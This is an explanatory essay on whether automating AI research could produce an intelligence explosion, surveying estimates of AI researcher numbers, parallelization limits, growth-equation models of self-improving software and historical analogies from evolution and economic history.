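2. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which stands in for one researcher-day.
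3. Dividing 10¹³ by 5 × 10⁵ gives 2 × 10⁷, or 20 million researchers.

A researcher-day might take ten times fewer tokens or ten times more, so the estimate of 20 million researchers could be as low as 2 million or as high as 200 million. The calculation uses all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, leaving none for its customers. It also assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power as today's systems. If it needed a thousand times as much for the same day's work, the estimate would fall from 20 million to 20,000. Today's systems are not yet at expert level on every task. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can solve, given hours or days.

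The method came from the earlier Epoch AI estimate, which had a median of 7 million digital workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only tasks that AI can already do. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows how many tokens are equivalent to a day of human work. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and at that rate OpenAI could run 80 million workers. GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of the software tasks in METR's tests, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a rough figure for the human brain's gives only about 100,000 workers.

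The same computers can run more copies of an AI or fewer, faster ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 one leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. Fifty million copies at human speed could do as much thinking in total, but each would take 50 times as long to finish a long chain of reasoning.

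Digital researchers working on AI would need computers to run experiments as well as to think. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, a standard AI chip, and used about 56% of them for training and experiments. If seven million digital researchers shared that 56%, there would be about one chip for every eleven of them. Some of the work would be slow however many chips they had, because a training run for a leading model can take three months or more.

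The effect of a workforce this size depends heavily on where the company puts it. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI laboratories have around 10,000 employees in total, so 7 million AI researchers would outnumber them 700 to one. The world's working population is hundreds of times larger than 7 million, so the new workers would make little difference if they were spread across the whole economy. The same workforce could therefore advance AI capability enormously but would do much less for the world's intellectual progress as a whole.

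### Whether numbers can replace quality

Alexander Chislenko, an AI theorist who took part in the 1998 exchange on Vinge's essay, warned against expecting too much from hardware. If we can model a small insect's intelligence now and have a million times more memory and speed in forty years, he argued, we will get a large number of very fast insects. Anything better would need better designs, which either slow humans or automated evolution would have to produce. This is a good objection to forecasts that go straight from faster chips to higher intelligence. It has much less force against a machine that already does a skilled person's work, because 20 million machine physicists would write a great many papers without any improvement in design.

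Progress in science hasn't required better brains so far. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, an essay on whether AI would be smarter or just faster, argues that scientists are probably no cleverer on average than in Galileo's day, and perhaps slightly less so now that there are so many of them. The scientific community still keeps getting better at research because new instruments and methods spread through it. The essay predicts that self-improving AI will look much like a faster version of that community. It argues that even 100,000 first-rate minds running 100 times faster than people would understand nothing that people couldn't have understood in enough centuries. On this view, such weak superhumanity would make the same discoveries as human science, but sooner.

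More's objection that humanity can already divide its research among many human-level minds is fair for science as a whole, but weaker for a field with only ten thousand researchers, which might have useful work for millions more.

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and then combine the results. A second identical factory doubles the output of robots, but a second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing. Economists' models allow for some duplication. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, raises research effort to the power of 3/4, so ten times as many researchers make progress 5.6 times as fast, and a thousand times as many make it 178 times as fast. But a formula like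 this sets no upper limit on how fast progress can be at any moment, given enough researchers.

Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. Nor could AI researchers skip the rounds by trying every possible model at once. A large model's parameters have so many possible settings that anything storing them all would be too big for light to cross within the age of the universe.

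Trammell therefore adds to the usual model what he calls parallelization technology, the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining research. Effective research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. If a field's technology could make use of only 100,000 researchers, for example, the rest of a workforce of 20 million would contribute nothing until the technology improved.

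In AI research, part of this limit comes from computations that can't start until earlier ones finish. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but don't shorten any of them. Coordination also limits the workforce, because a million researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work and keep up with one another's results. Machines should be much better at this than people, because their copies can start with identical training and share code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell therefore thinks switching from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together.

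Identical training also gives the copies the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Niels Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but today's are much less varied.

If AI research also keeps enlarging the AI workforce, the outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it at least keeps pace with the workforce, the usual models still hold and progress can explode. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

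Hardly anyone has tried to measure this. Trammell gives good reasons to expect a limit but doesn't estimate where it lies. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find when extra agents mostly duplicate work. He still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past.

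Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, so a large increase could speed it up substantially. The first claim seems right, but the gain from adding researchers could be much smaller than the loss from removing them. A laboratory that loses nine-tenths of its staff has to drop good projects, while one that grows tenfold has to take on less promising ones. They also concede that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Copying helps here because a company can make all its copies from its best system, but it can't copy the best living physicist.

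### The returns to intelligence

Amodei's essay considers these advantages and limits together. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, a higher standard than human-level machine intelligence, and it runs in millions of copies. Economists call the extra output from a little more of one input its marginal return. Amodei argues that the marginal return to intelligence in research will be small once something else runs short, just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five likely limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the inherent complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Over time, intelligence can be used to get around many of them, for example by developing a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment.

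In biology, Amodei guesses that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He reasons that more than half of all progress in the field comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, and many could have been made years earlier, so he infers that a shortage of talent limits the rate of discovery. The repeated successes are ambiguous evidence for this, because a famous discovery also brings a scientist more money and better students for the next one.

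Faster thinking alone couldn't produce a tenfold gain. Under Amdahl's law, one line of work can run ten times faster only if waiting takes up less than a tenth of its original time, and in biology, animal experiments can take months and human ones years. Amodei expects most of the gain to come from pursuing many independent discoveries at once. If experiments impose a fixed delay of a few years, very few discoveries can arrive before it ends, but a great many can arrive afterwards. That would explain why he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both mean progress at least a hundred times as fast.

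Amodei's numbers are guesses, as he says himself. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) gives a model for calculating the returns to intelligence in a given field. The returns depend on what share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. They can therefore differ greatly between cancer drugs and software, and researchers could measure all three factors for each field.

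A reader in an online discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest people for five to ten years. Amodei expects AI to build better AI, but says in a footnote that the effect will be smaller than people might imagine, because other limits will eventually matter more. The reader's objection to the essay as a forecast is serious, but the same assumption makes the essay useful as an estimate of what AI would add to science if it did not build better AI. Even so, a tenfold gain may be too much to expect from machines that only match skilled people.

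### A jump in output or faster growth

Hanson argued in 1998 that faster thinking would raise output only once. A machine that calculates faster lowers the cost of certain kinds of production, so world output jumps, but the lower cost does not make output grow faster afterwards.

Hanson pointed out that average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the previous century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers far more effective, yet chips had not begun to improve faster, because the design problems had become harder. He allowed that growth might speed up as the world economy gets bigger, and that more capable minds would make it bigger. But this process would have been going on for thousands of years, so he saw no reason to expect anything faster than a continuation of the historical acceleration.

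The Foresight Institute essay implies a different result. It assumes that knowledge would follow the same path as in a purely human future, only sooner. If machines made progress along that path ten times faster, an index of new knowledge that had been growing 5% a year would grow about 63% a year, which is a growth effect. On Hanson's account, the index would jump and then return to growing 5% a year.

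Which of them is right depends on why knowledge was growing. It grew partly because the world kept adding researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that research effort rose 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. Making every researcher ten times faster doesn't make the number of researchers grow ten times faster. In the standard growth model that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses, where ideas get harder to find, a fixed population of automated researchers can't sustain exponential growth. A fixed stock of human-level machines would therefore produce something close to Hanson's level effect, with a large jump in mathematics and algorithms and a smaller one where experiments are slow. Growth might drop below its old rate for a time, because the human researchers, whose numbers had been rising, would be a small part of the total.

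Even if the machines never improve, the number of AI researchers can still grow, because companies can buy more chips. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the number of AI researchers only doubled each year, it would grow as much in one year as human research effort used to grow in about sixteen. Knowledge could then grow unusually fast for as long as companies could keep paying for the chips and finding the electricity to run them. After that, the number of AI researchers could rise further only with better software or cheaper hardware.

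## Mathematical models of machines improving machines

Whether extra researchers bring a one-time jump or a lasting acceleration depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, and on whether progress itself creates more researchers. The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that can represent both, and most recent models of AI improving AI start from it:

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

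*A* is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually means the efficiency of AI software, so when *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much work. The left-hand side, d*A*/d*t*, is how much *A* rises per unit of time. *L* is research labour, measured as the number of researchers, with faster ones counting for more. The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in one another's way. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number multiplies the rate by only about 1.7.

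The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δ *L*^λ *A*^(−β), which falls as *A* rises. With β at 1.5 and a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate to about 35% of what it was. Steady growth therefore requires a growing supply of researchers, and technology then grows λ/β times as fast as research labour. If λ is 0.75, β is 1.5 and research labour grows 4% a year, technology grows 2% a year. These values are only for illustration.

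### More researchers without feedback

Suppose that machines multiply research labour by ten in a single day, that research labour then resumes growing at 4% a year, and that better technology adds no further researchers. Technological growth immediately rises by a factor of 10^0.75, or about 5.6, from 2% to about 11% a year. It then drifts back towards 2% because the larger workforce uses up the easier ideas sooner.

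| Years after the jump | Growth of technology | Level compared with no machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.2% a year | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.1% a year | 1.7 |
| 25 | 3.3% a year | 2.3 |
| 50 | 2.4% a year | 2.8 |
| Eventually | 2.0% a year | 3.2 |

The last row follows from rearranging the equation to show that *A*^β rises in proportion to all the research effort ever made, after allowing for duplication. In the long run, nearly all of that effort comes after the jump, so the total is 10^λ times what it would have been without it. This makes *A* higher by a factor of 10^(λ/β), or 3.2 here.

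This is a level effect, as Hanson argued in words, but it takes decades to complete. Someone who measured growth only during the first ten years would find rates between 5% and 11%, and could easily mistake the change in the growth rate for a permanent one.

### When software supplies the researchers

The feedback comes in when AI systems do all the research. The amount of research labour is then the computing power available for running them, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of their software, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into the equation gives

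d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β)

and the percentage growth rate becomes δ *C*^λ *A*^(λ−β). A rise in *A* now has two effects on growth. It makes the next idea harder to find, which lowers growth through β, and it enlarges the workforce, which raises growth through λ. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up even though nobody adds a chip. The condition is usually written with the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, and progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, that exponent is 1.25, while *r* in the sense used here is 1.5. Both pass 1 at the same point.)

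The ratio *r* = λ/β also set the size of the one-time gain, and feeding that gain back into research shows why 1 is the threshold. With *r* at 0.5, ten times as many researchers eventually raise software efficiency 3.2-fold. That makes the workforce another 3.2 times larger, which eventually raises efficiency a further 1.8-fold, then 1.3-fold, and so on. Multiplied together, these gains approach tenfold, compared with a level effect of 3.2-fold without the feedback. With *r* at 1.5, the first gain is 32-fold and the next 178-fold, and the gains keep growing without limit.

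If the first doubling of *A* takes a year and *r* is 0.5 (λ = 0.75, β = 1.5), the next three take 1.7, 2.8 and 4.8 years, so progress slows down even though machines are doing all the research. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes a year. If *r* is 1.5 (λ = 0.75, β = 0.5), each doubling takes about 16% less time than the last, and *A* becomes infinite in the model after 6.3 years.

A value just above 1 is enough for singular growth in the model, but the singularity may come too late to affect anyone alive today. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.74, the same calculation puts it about 145 years away, and for the first few decades the curve would be very hard to distinguish from steady growth.

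*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of model to show why an intelligence explosion might not follow once machines can design better machines, although Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. The paper also gives a rule for models with more parts, based on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. The rule is to multiply the elasticities along each path by which the level of *A* affects further progress in *A*, then add the products. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates with no growth in outside inputs. In the equation above, the direct path contributes 1 − β and the path through the AI workforce contributes λ, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

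The basic equation leaves out a possible bottleneck, the chips that researchers need for experiments. Suppose research effort depends equally on thinking and on experiments, so that each has an exponent of one half, and the chips for experiments are fixed. The path through the workforce then contributes only half of λ, so acceleration requires *r* above 2. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, extra thinkers eventually add nothing.

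According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow in this way. Small experiments already predict some results at larger scales, and AI researchers might find better ways to extrapolate from them.

Elasticities can also change as technology advances. Progress might accelerate while AI takes over the easy parts of research, then slow when experiments or human judgement become scarce. Cunningham and colleagues stress that a total above 1 today may not stay above 1, though they think even a temporary acceleration would be notable.

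### Rounds that take time

In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of a speed explosion, computer speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in half a year, and so on, reaching infinity after four years. In the standard equation, this corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, meaning that adding researchers does not make each one less productive and ideas never get harder to find. If β is 0.5 instead, the doublings take 2 years, 1.4 years, 1 year and so on, and speed reaches infinity after 6.8 years. If β is 1, every doubling takes two years.

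Even on Solomonoff's own assumptions, the example breaks down long before the fourth year ends. The twentieth doubling would take about two minutes, during which someone would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

A differential equation hides this difficulty because it lets every tiny improvement feed back into research at once. Real improvements come in rounds. A laboratory has an idea, tests it, trains a new system and then puts that system to work. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, by analogy with epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and has proved what it must do for growth to be singular. Two conditions are both necessary, and together they are enough:

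1. The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
2. The gains from all the rounds must add up to infinity.

If only finitely many rounds of improvement fit in before some date, and each adds a finite amount, capability at that date is finite. If infinitely many rounds fit in but their gains add up to a finite total, capability stays below that total. If infinitely many rounds fit in and their total gain grows without limit, capability passes every finite level before that date.

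The first condition is stricter than it may look. If the first round takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the *n*th 12/*n*, the millionth round takes about 32 seconds, but the total time still grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If each round instead takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many rounds take ten years in total. A singularity then follows even if each round adds a fixed amount to capability.

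Larger gains per round can't produce a singularity if generation times stop shrinking. If every round takes six months, capability stays finite at every date, however much each round adds. Ord therefore thinks that growth faster than exponential would usually fall short of a singularity, whereas in the standard equation it always reaches one.

But finite growth can be extreme. Suppose each round takes six months, and the first doubles capability, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. After ten rounds, or five years, capability has risen by a factor of 36 quadrillion. Ord's theorem therefore helps a lot in judging which equations make sense, but very little in judging whether an intelligence explosion would be manageable.

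It also shows why doubling times can mislead. In the example with six-month rounds, the doubling time falls towards zero because each round contains more doublings than the last. Someone who tracked only the doubling time would expect a singularity. Ord therefore suggests that AI companies might have to report their generation times.

By Ord's account, those times can range from seconds for rewriting the software wrapped around a model, to months for improving the main stage of training, to decades for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips. The fastest rounds improve only a small part of the whole, so they would probably stop producing gains if nothing else changed. Ord argues that each kind of round probably has some minimum length, though nobody has measured it. Chan and colleagues suggest that continuing to improve the same trained model, instead of training a new one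 each time, could shorten rounds, but it is unclear how far this can go.

If a round of improvement has a minimum length, growth might pass through several stages. Suppose each round raises capability by 50%. While people do the research, a round takes a year, so capability grows 50% a year. AI then shortens the rounds, and growth accelerates. If rounds can't get shorter than a month, the acceleration ends when capability is growing about 130-fold a year. Growth is then exponential again, at a much higher rate than before, so the model has a growth effect during this stage. Capability plateaus when improvements run out.

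Ord also concludes that measuring returns over a limited period can't establish whether growth is singular, because that depends on the entire future course of the process. A measured *r* above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 is some evidence against one, but *r* could change as capability rises.

### Tasks that machines can't yet do

The standard equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so a large enough number of weak researchers can replace any strong one. Karthik Tadepalli points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

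Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and the rest of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli assumes that a better result on a task is equivalent to the same result with less computing power.

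The tasks are complements, so a lot of progress on one only partly makes up for a lack of progress on another. The parameter σ (sigma) measures how far it can. If σ is 0, one task can't make up for another at all, and higher values make substitution easier. People can move to the tasks that AI can't do, but there are only so many people. Even with unlimited AI labour, research effort therefore can't exceed a certain multiple of what the people could do alone:

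| Tasks AI can do | Limit if σ = 0 | Limit if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

The middle column gives the same limits as Amdahl's law. The right-hand column uses the main value of σ in Tadepalli's calculations. Its limits are so much higher that the choice of σ matters at least as much as the share of tasks automated.

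If only efficiency improves, research effort rises towards one of these limits and levels off. If only capability improves, AI labour is scarce. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power to do the work of another 9,000. However many tasks AI learns to do, research effort can't exceed that of 10,000 people, because the same computers have to cover all the tasks. Growth then fades, because new ideas keep getting harder to find while the workforce stays fixed.

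An explosion in this model therefore requires two conditions at once. Let η (eta) be the percentage by which efficiency rises when technology rises by 1%, and μ (mu) the percentage by which the share of tasks that only people can do falls. The conditions are

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The first condition is the familiar one that *r* must be above 1, applied to efficiency. The second is a similar test of whether human-only tasks are disappearing fast enough, and the outcome depends on the smaller of the two numbers. With λ at 0.75, β at 0.5, η at 1 and σ at 0.61, the first number is 1.5, well above 1. To meet the second condition, each doubling of technology must eliminate about a sixth of the remaining human-only tasks. If it eliminates only an eighth, progress eventually slows.

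In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks done by humans keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and an explosion can happen anyway. Earlier models assumed full automation and were used to study whether progress would then accelerate, which made human-level AI research look like the decisive threshold. Tadepalli's model has no such threshold, and the speed of automation matters more than its completion.

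That result depends on μ staying constant, so that the last tasks are proportionally as easy to eliminate as the first. If AI learned the final 5% of research tasks much more slowly than the others, people would remain a bottleneck. The model also includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the chips used to train new systems and test ideas. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Because the model is continuous, acceleration always ends in a singularity, which Ord's discrete version would usually prevent.

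### Software, chips and the wider economy

AI research could improve more than software, and two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone can do so together. Suppose that *r* is 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chip design, and that AI does all the research on both. With a fixed budget for chips, the amount of AI labour is proportional to the efficiency of the software times the efficiency of the chips, so improving either one increases the labour available for research on both. In this simple case, growth accelerates if the two values of *r* add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 1.3.

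*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition for explosive growth in an economy with many kinds of research. Growth becomes explosive if two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The first loop is technological, in which advances in one field make research in others more productive. The second is economic, in which higher output pays for more research and computing power. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

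Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. A task in chip research counts for about ten times as much as a task in producing final goods, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has historically risen more slowly for chips than in other fields.

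The 13% figure is so low partly because the model combines tasks using a standard form called Cobb-Douglas, in which more work on one set of tasks always raises output, even if work on all the others stays constant. If machines do 13% of the tasks and their work on those tasks increases a thousandfold, output rises about 2.5-fold. Another thousandfold increase raises output 2.5-fold again, and so on without limit. In an economy where the human tasks could limit total output, the second gain would be smaller than the first, and growth would trail off.

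Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the 13% figure and the six-year simulation leave out such bottlenecks, which they consider important. They also find that explosive growth remains possible with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This condition is similar to Tadepalli's capability condition, so both models depend on a rate of automation that may not last. Davidson and colleagues add that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth.

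Adding hardware strengthens the feedback but slows it down. Chan and colleagues note that companies can deploy better software almost immediately, while better hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are the judgements of people who work on such models. They suggest that the loops most likely to keep accelerating also take the longest to complete each cycle, so they may be the least likely to compress years of progress into months.

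Physical production has its own feedback loop, which can increase output even if knowledge advances no faster than before. If machines can do all the work of making more machines, their number can keep doubling at a fixed rate as long as there are enough materials and energy. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economics of full automation, conclude that this alone would raise economic growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change, but might not produce it without automated production.

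### Limits, and the step from AI to knowledge

In all of these equations, *A* can always double again, though each doubling may take more research. Real chips and algorithms can't improve forever, and Ord shows how a limit could be modeled with an extra term that slows growth. The term would be tiny at first but would dominate near the limit, turning explosive growth into an S-shaped curve. The limit might come from physics, but also from missing training data, the kind of neural network in use, or weaknesses in the AI that started the process. Progress could therefore stop far below the best intelligence that physics allows.

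How much the acceleration matters also depends on how far software efficiency can improve. Suppose *r* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year. If software can become only a thousand times more efficient, the ten doublings take 5.2 years, about half the ten years they would take without acceleration. If it can become a million times more efficient, the twenty doublings take 6.1 years instead of twenty.

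These models also describe a narrower kind of progress than the term "intelligence explosion" suggests. *A* usually measures efficiency, so a rise in *A* means more AI researchers of the same quality, which Ord calls a labour explosion. The models therefore understate the possible progress, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But they may overstate how broadly AI would improve. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities, such as finding faster algorithms, from the broad abilities that most other work requires, and AI could improve explosively at the first but slowly at the second.

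Modelling the world's intellectual progress requires a second use of the standard equation, with *A* as the world's knowledge and *L* as everyone and everything doing research. Suppose a software intelligence explosion expands the AI workforce enough to raise research labour a millionfold, and then reaches its limit. For the rest of science, this is a very large version of the first case, in which research labour rises once and then returns to growing 4% a year. With λ at 0.75 and β at 1.5, knowledge eventually reaches a thousand times the level it would otherwise have had, and its growth returns to 2% a year. Singular growth in a model of AI software is therefore compatible with a level effect on the world's knowledge.

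In the equation, most of the early gain arrives implausibly fast. Within a year of the millionfold jump, knowledge would be 96 times higher than without it, equivalent to about 230 years of progress at the old rate. Nobody could run the experiments for that in a year. The equation gives this figure because it assumes that any number of researchers can work usefully at the same time, an assumption Trammell rejects. In Trammell's version, a low *r* still rules out an explosion from software alone, but a high *r* no longer guarantees one, because the means of dividing and coordinating research must improve too. If the same limit applied to science as a whole, the thousandfold gain would be spread over a much longer period, and the annual growth rate might never show a clear break.

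## Earlier jumps in intelligence, technology and growth

Nobody has yet seen what happens when machines do all the research in a field, so people on both sides have looked for clues in older changes: the evolution of the human brain, the growth of the world economy, sudden advances in particular technologies and the rising cost of better computer chips.

### Brains and culture

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same anatomy, but only people have built telescopes and flown to the Moon. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses human evolution to argue that improvements in the design of a mind can bring very large returns, and that such improvements didn't become much harder to find on the way to human intelligence.

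If they had, he argued, each stage of human evolution should have taken far longer than the one before. But *Homo erectus* appeared about 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, and modern humans about 1.8 million years after that. Yudkowsky admitted that we can't tell from three names in the fossil record how much thinking improved at each stage. He also relied on brain sizes, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat, which he read as signs of steady or slightly accelerating progress.

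His better argument starts from the brain's energy use, which is roughly 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so better designs must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

Our ancestors became more intelligent without needing brains a hundred times larger, which counts against any theory in which each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. As Yudkowsky concedes, this is only weak evidence about the size of the returns. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3 among people today.

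Stronger selection could also explain the apparent acceleration. As our ancestors came to compete more by thinking, selection for better brains probably became stronger, so the same returns would have produced faster change. Yudkowsky replies that the returns can't have fallen very far, or evolution would have stalled. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of half a million this takes about 875 generations. Mutations with much smaller benefits would mostly have disappeared.

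AI Impacts objects that evolution was not optimising for the things people are unusually good at, such as science. It favoured animals that prospered physically and socially in the short term, and by that standard early humans may not have been far ahead of their relatives. Chimpanzees may be bad at mathematics partly because being good at it never helped them have more offspring. Engineers trying to build a mathematician, by contrast, would probably build many mediocre ones first. I think this is the most serious problem with treating the gap between chimpanzees and people as a forecast of sudden progress in AI.

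Culture may also account for much of the gap. People share what they learn through language and writing, and there are far more people than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that this was a one-time gain, since a species can cross the threshold of accumulating knowledge only once. He answers that people may have only barely crossed it. Thousands of copies of Einstein that could transfer whole skills to one another would share knowledge far better than we do. The first 1% of sharing might still have been more valuable than the other 99%, but printing seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech, which suggests that improvements in sharing continued to help.

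AI systems learn from human writing, so they start with most of the benefit of culture. They could add faster copying and sharing between machines.

Extending the argument from evolution to self-improving machines requires another assumption. Natural selection improved brains from outside, at a fairly constant pace, and smarter apes did not make selection more effective. Yudkowsky argues that a mind able to redesign itself would climb the same curve ever faster, or stall near the bottom because it was too weak to find useful improvements. He expects engineers to face an easier curve than evolution did because they can plan, whereas evolution has rarely produced a freely rotating wheel because half a wheel is useless to an animal. This is some reason to doubt that human intelligence is close to a natural ceiling, but it doesn't establish whether *r* is above 1 for AI research.

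### When more people meant more ideas

Economic history contains a feedback loop in which progress produced more researchers. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) models this loop by assuming that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. A population twice as large therefore advances technology twice as fast. Until recently, better technology also mostly led to more people instead of richer ones, so a larger population produced more inventions, which in turn supported a larger population.

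Kremer's model predicts that the population's growth rate will be proportional to its size, a form of singular growth. The data fit this prediction well for most of history. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. In Kremer's main estimate, each additional billion people is associated with an increase of about 0.52 percentage points in annual growth. For the 1.6 billion people alive in 1900, that implies growth of 0.85% a year, and the actual rate was 0.83%.

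A common cause could make population and its growth rate rise together, so Kremer also compared regions that had no technological contact before 1500. Those with more land, and therefore more people to begin with, had faster technological change. This supports the claim that people were the source of the ideas, though there were few separate regions to compare.

The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. For the 4.45 billion people alive in 1980, Kremer's line implies growth of 2.3% a year, but the actual rate was 1.8%, and it has fallen a lot since. New ideas still raised incomes, but the extra income no longer led to more people. AI could restore that link, because a company can spend its income on chips to run more machine researchers.

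The old loop was also stronger than the software loop in one respect. If land accounts for a third of the value of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, doubling the level of technology eventually supports eight times as many people. In the standard software model, doubling efficiency only doubles the AI workforce. Growth could therefore have accelerated over human history even if ideas were getting harder to find fast enough to prevent a software intelligence explosion. But each round of the old loop took a human generation.

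### Smooth acceleration or separate growth modes

World output shows a similar pattern. According to the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, output took about 1,000 years to double after the year 0. The next three doublings took 600, 200 and 100 years. By 1975 a doubling took only 15 years, but the next took 20, and the one after that took even longer.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits a model of accelerating growth with random shocks to estimates of output since 10,000 BC. Output in the fitted model reaches infinity around 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman takes this as a sign of instability in the economy, not as a literal forecast. He illustrates the source of the acceleration with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles all four inputs, output quadruples, because there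 are twice as many resources and each is twice as productive. The larger output funds more investment, so in the next round the inputs triple and output rises ninefold. If technology stood still, growth would not accelerate in this way.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson read the same history as a series of separate periods, or "modes", each with its own steady growth rate. He found that three modes fit estimates of world output over two million years.

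| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |
| Next mode, if the pattern continues | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | unknown |

The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. Dividing 6.3 years by similar factors gives the doubling time in the last row. Hanson wrote the first version in September 1998, while arguing against Vinge's supporters that faster thinking alone would not raise growth. He pointed to predictions that computers would bring a new growth mode by taking over most human labour, and cited his own model from the same month, in which the economy's doubling time might fall to about a year or much less. These predictions are compatible with his argument against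 Vinge's supporters, since machines could also raise growth by replacing workers.

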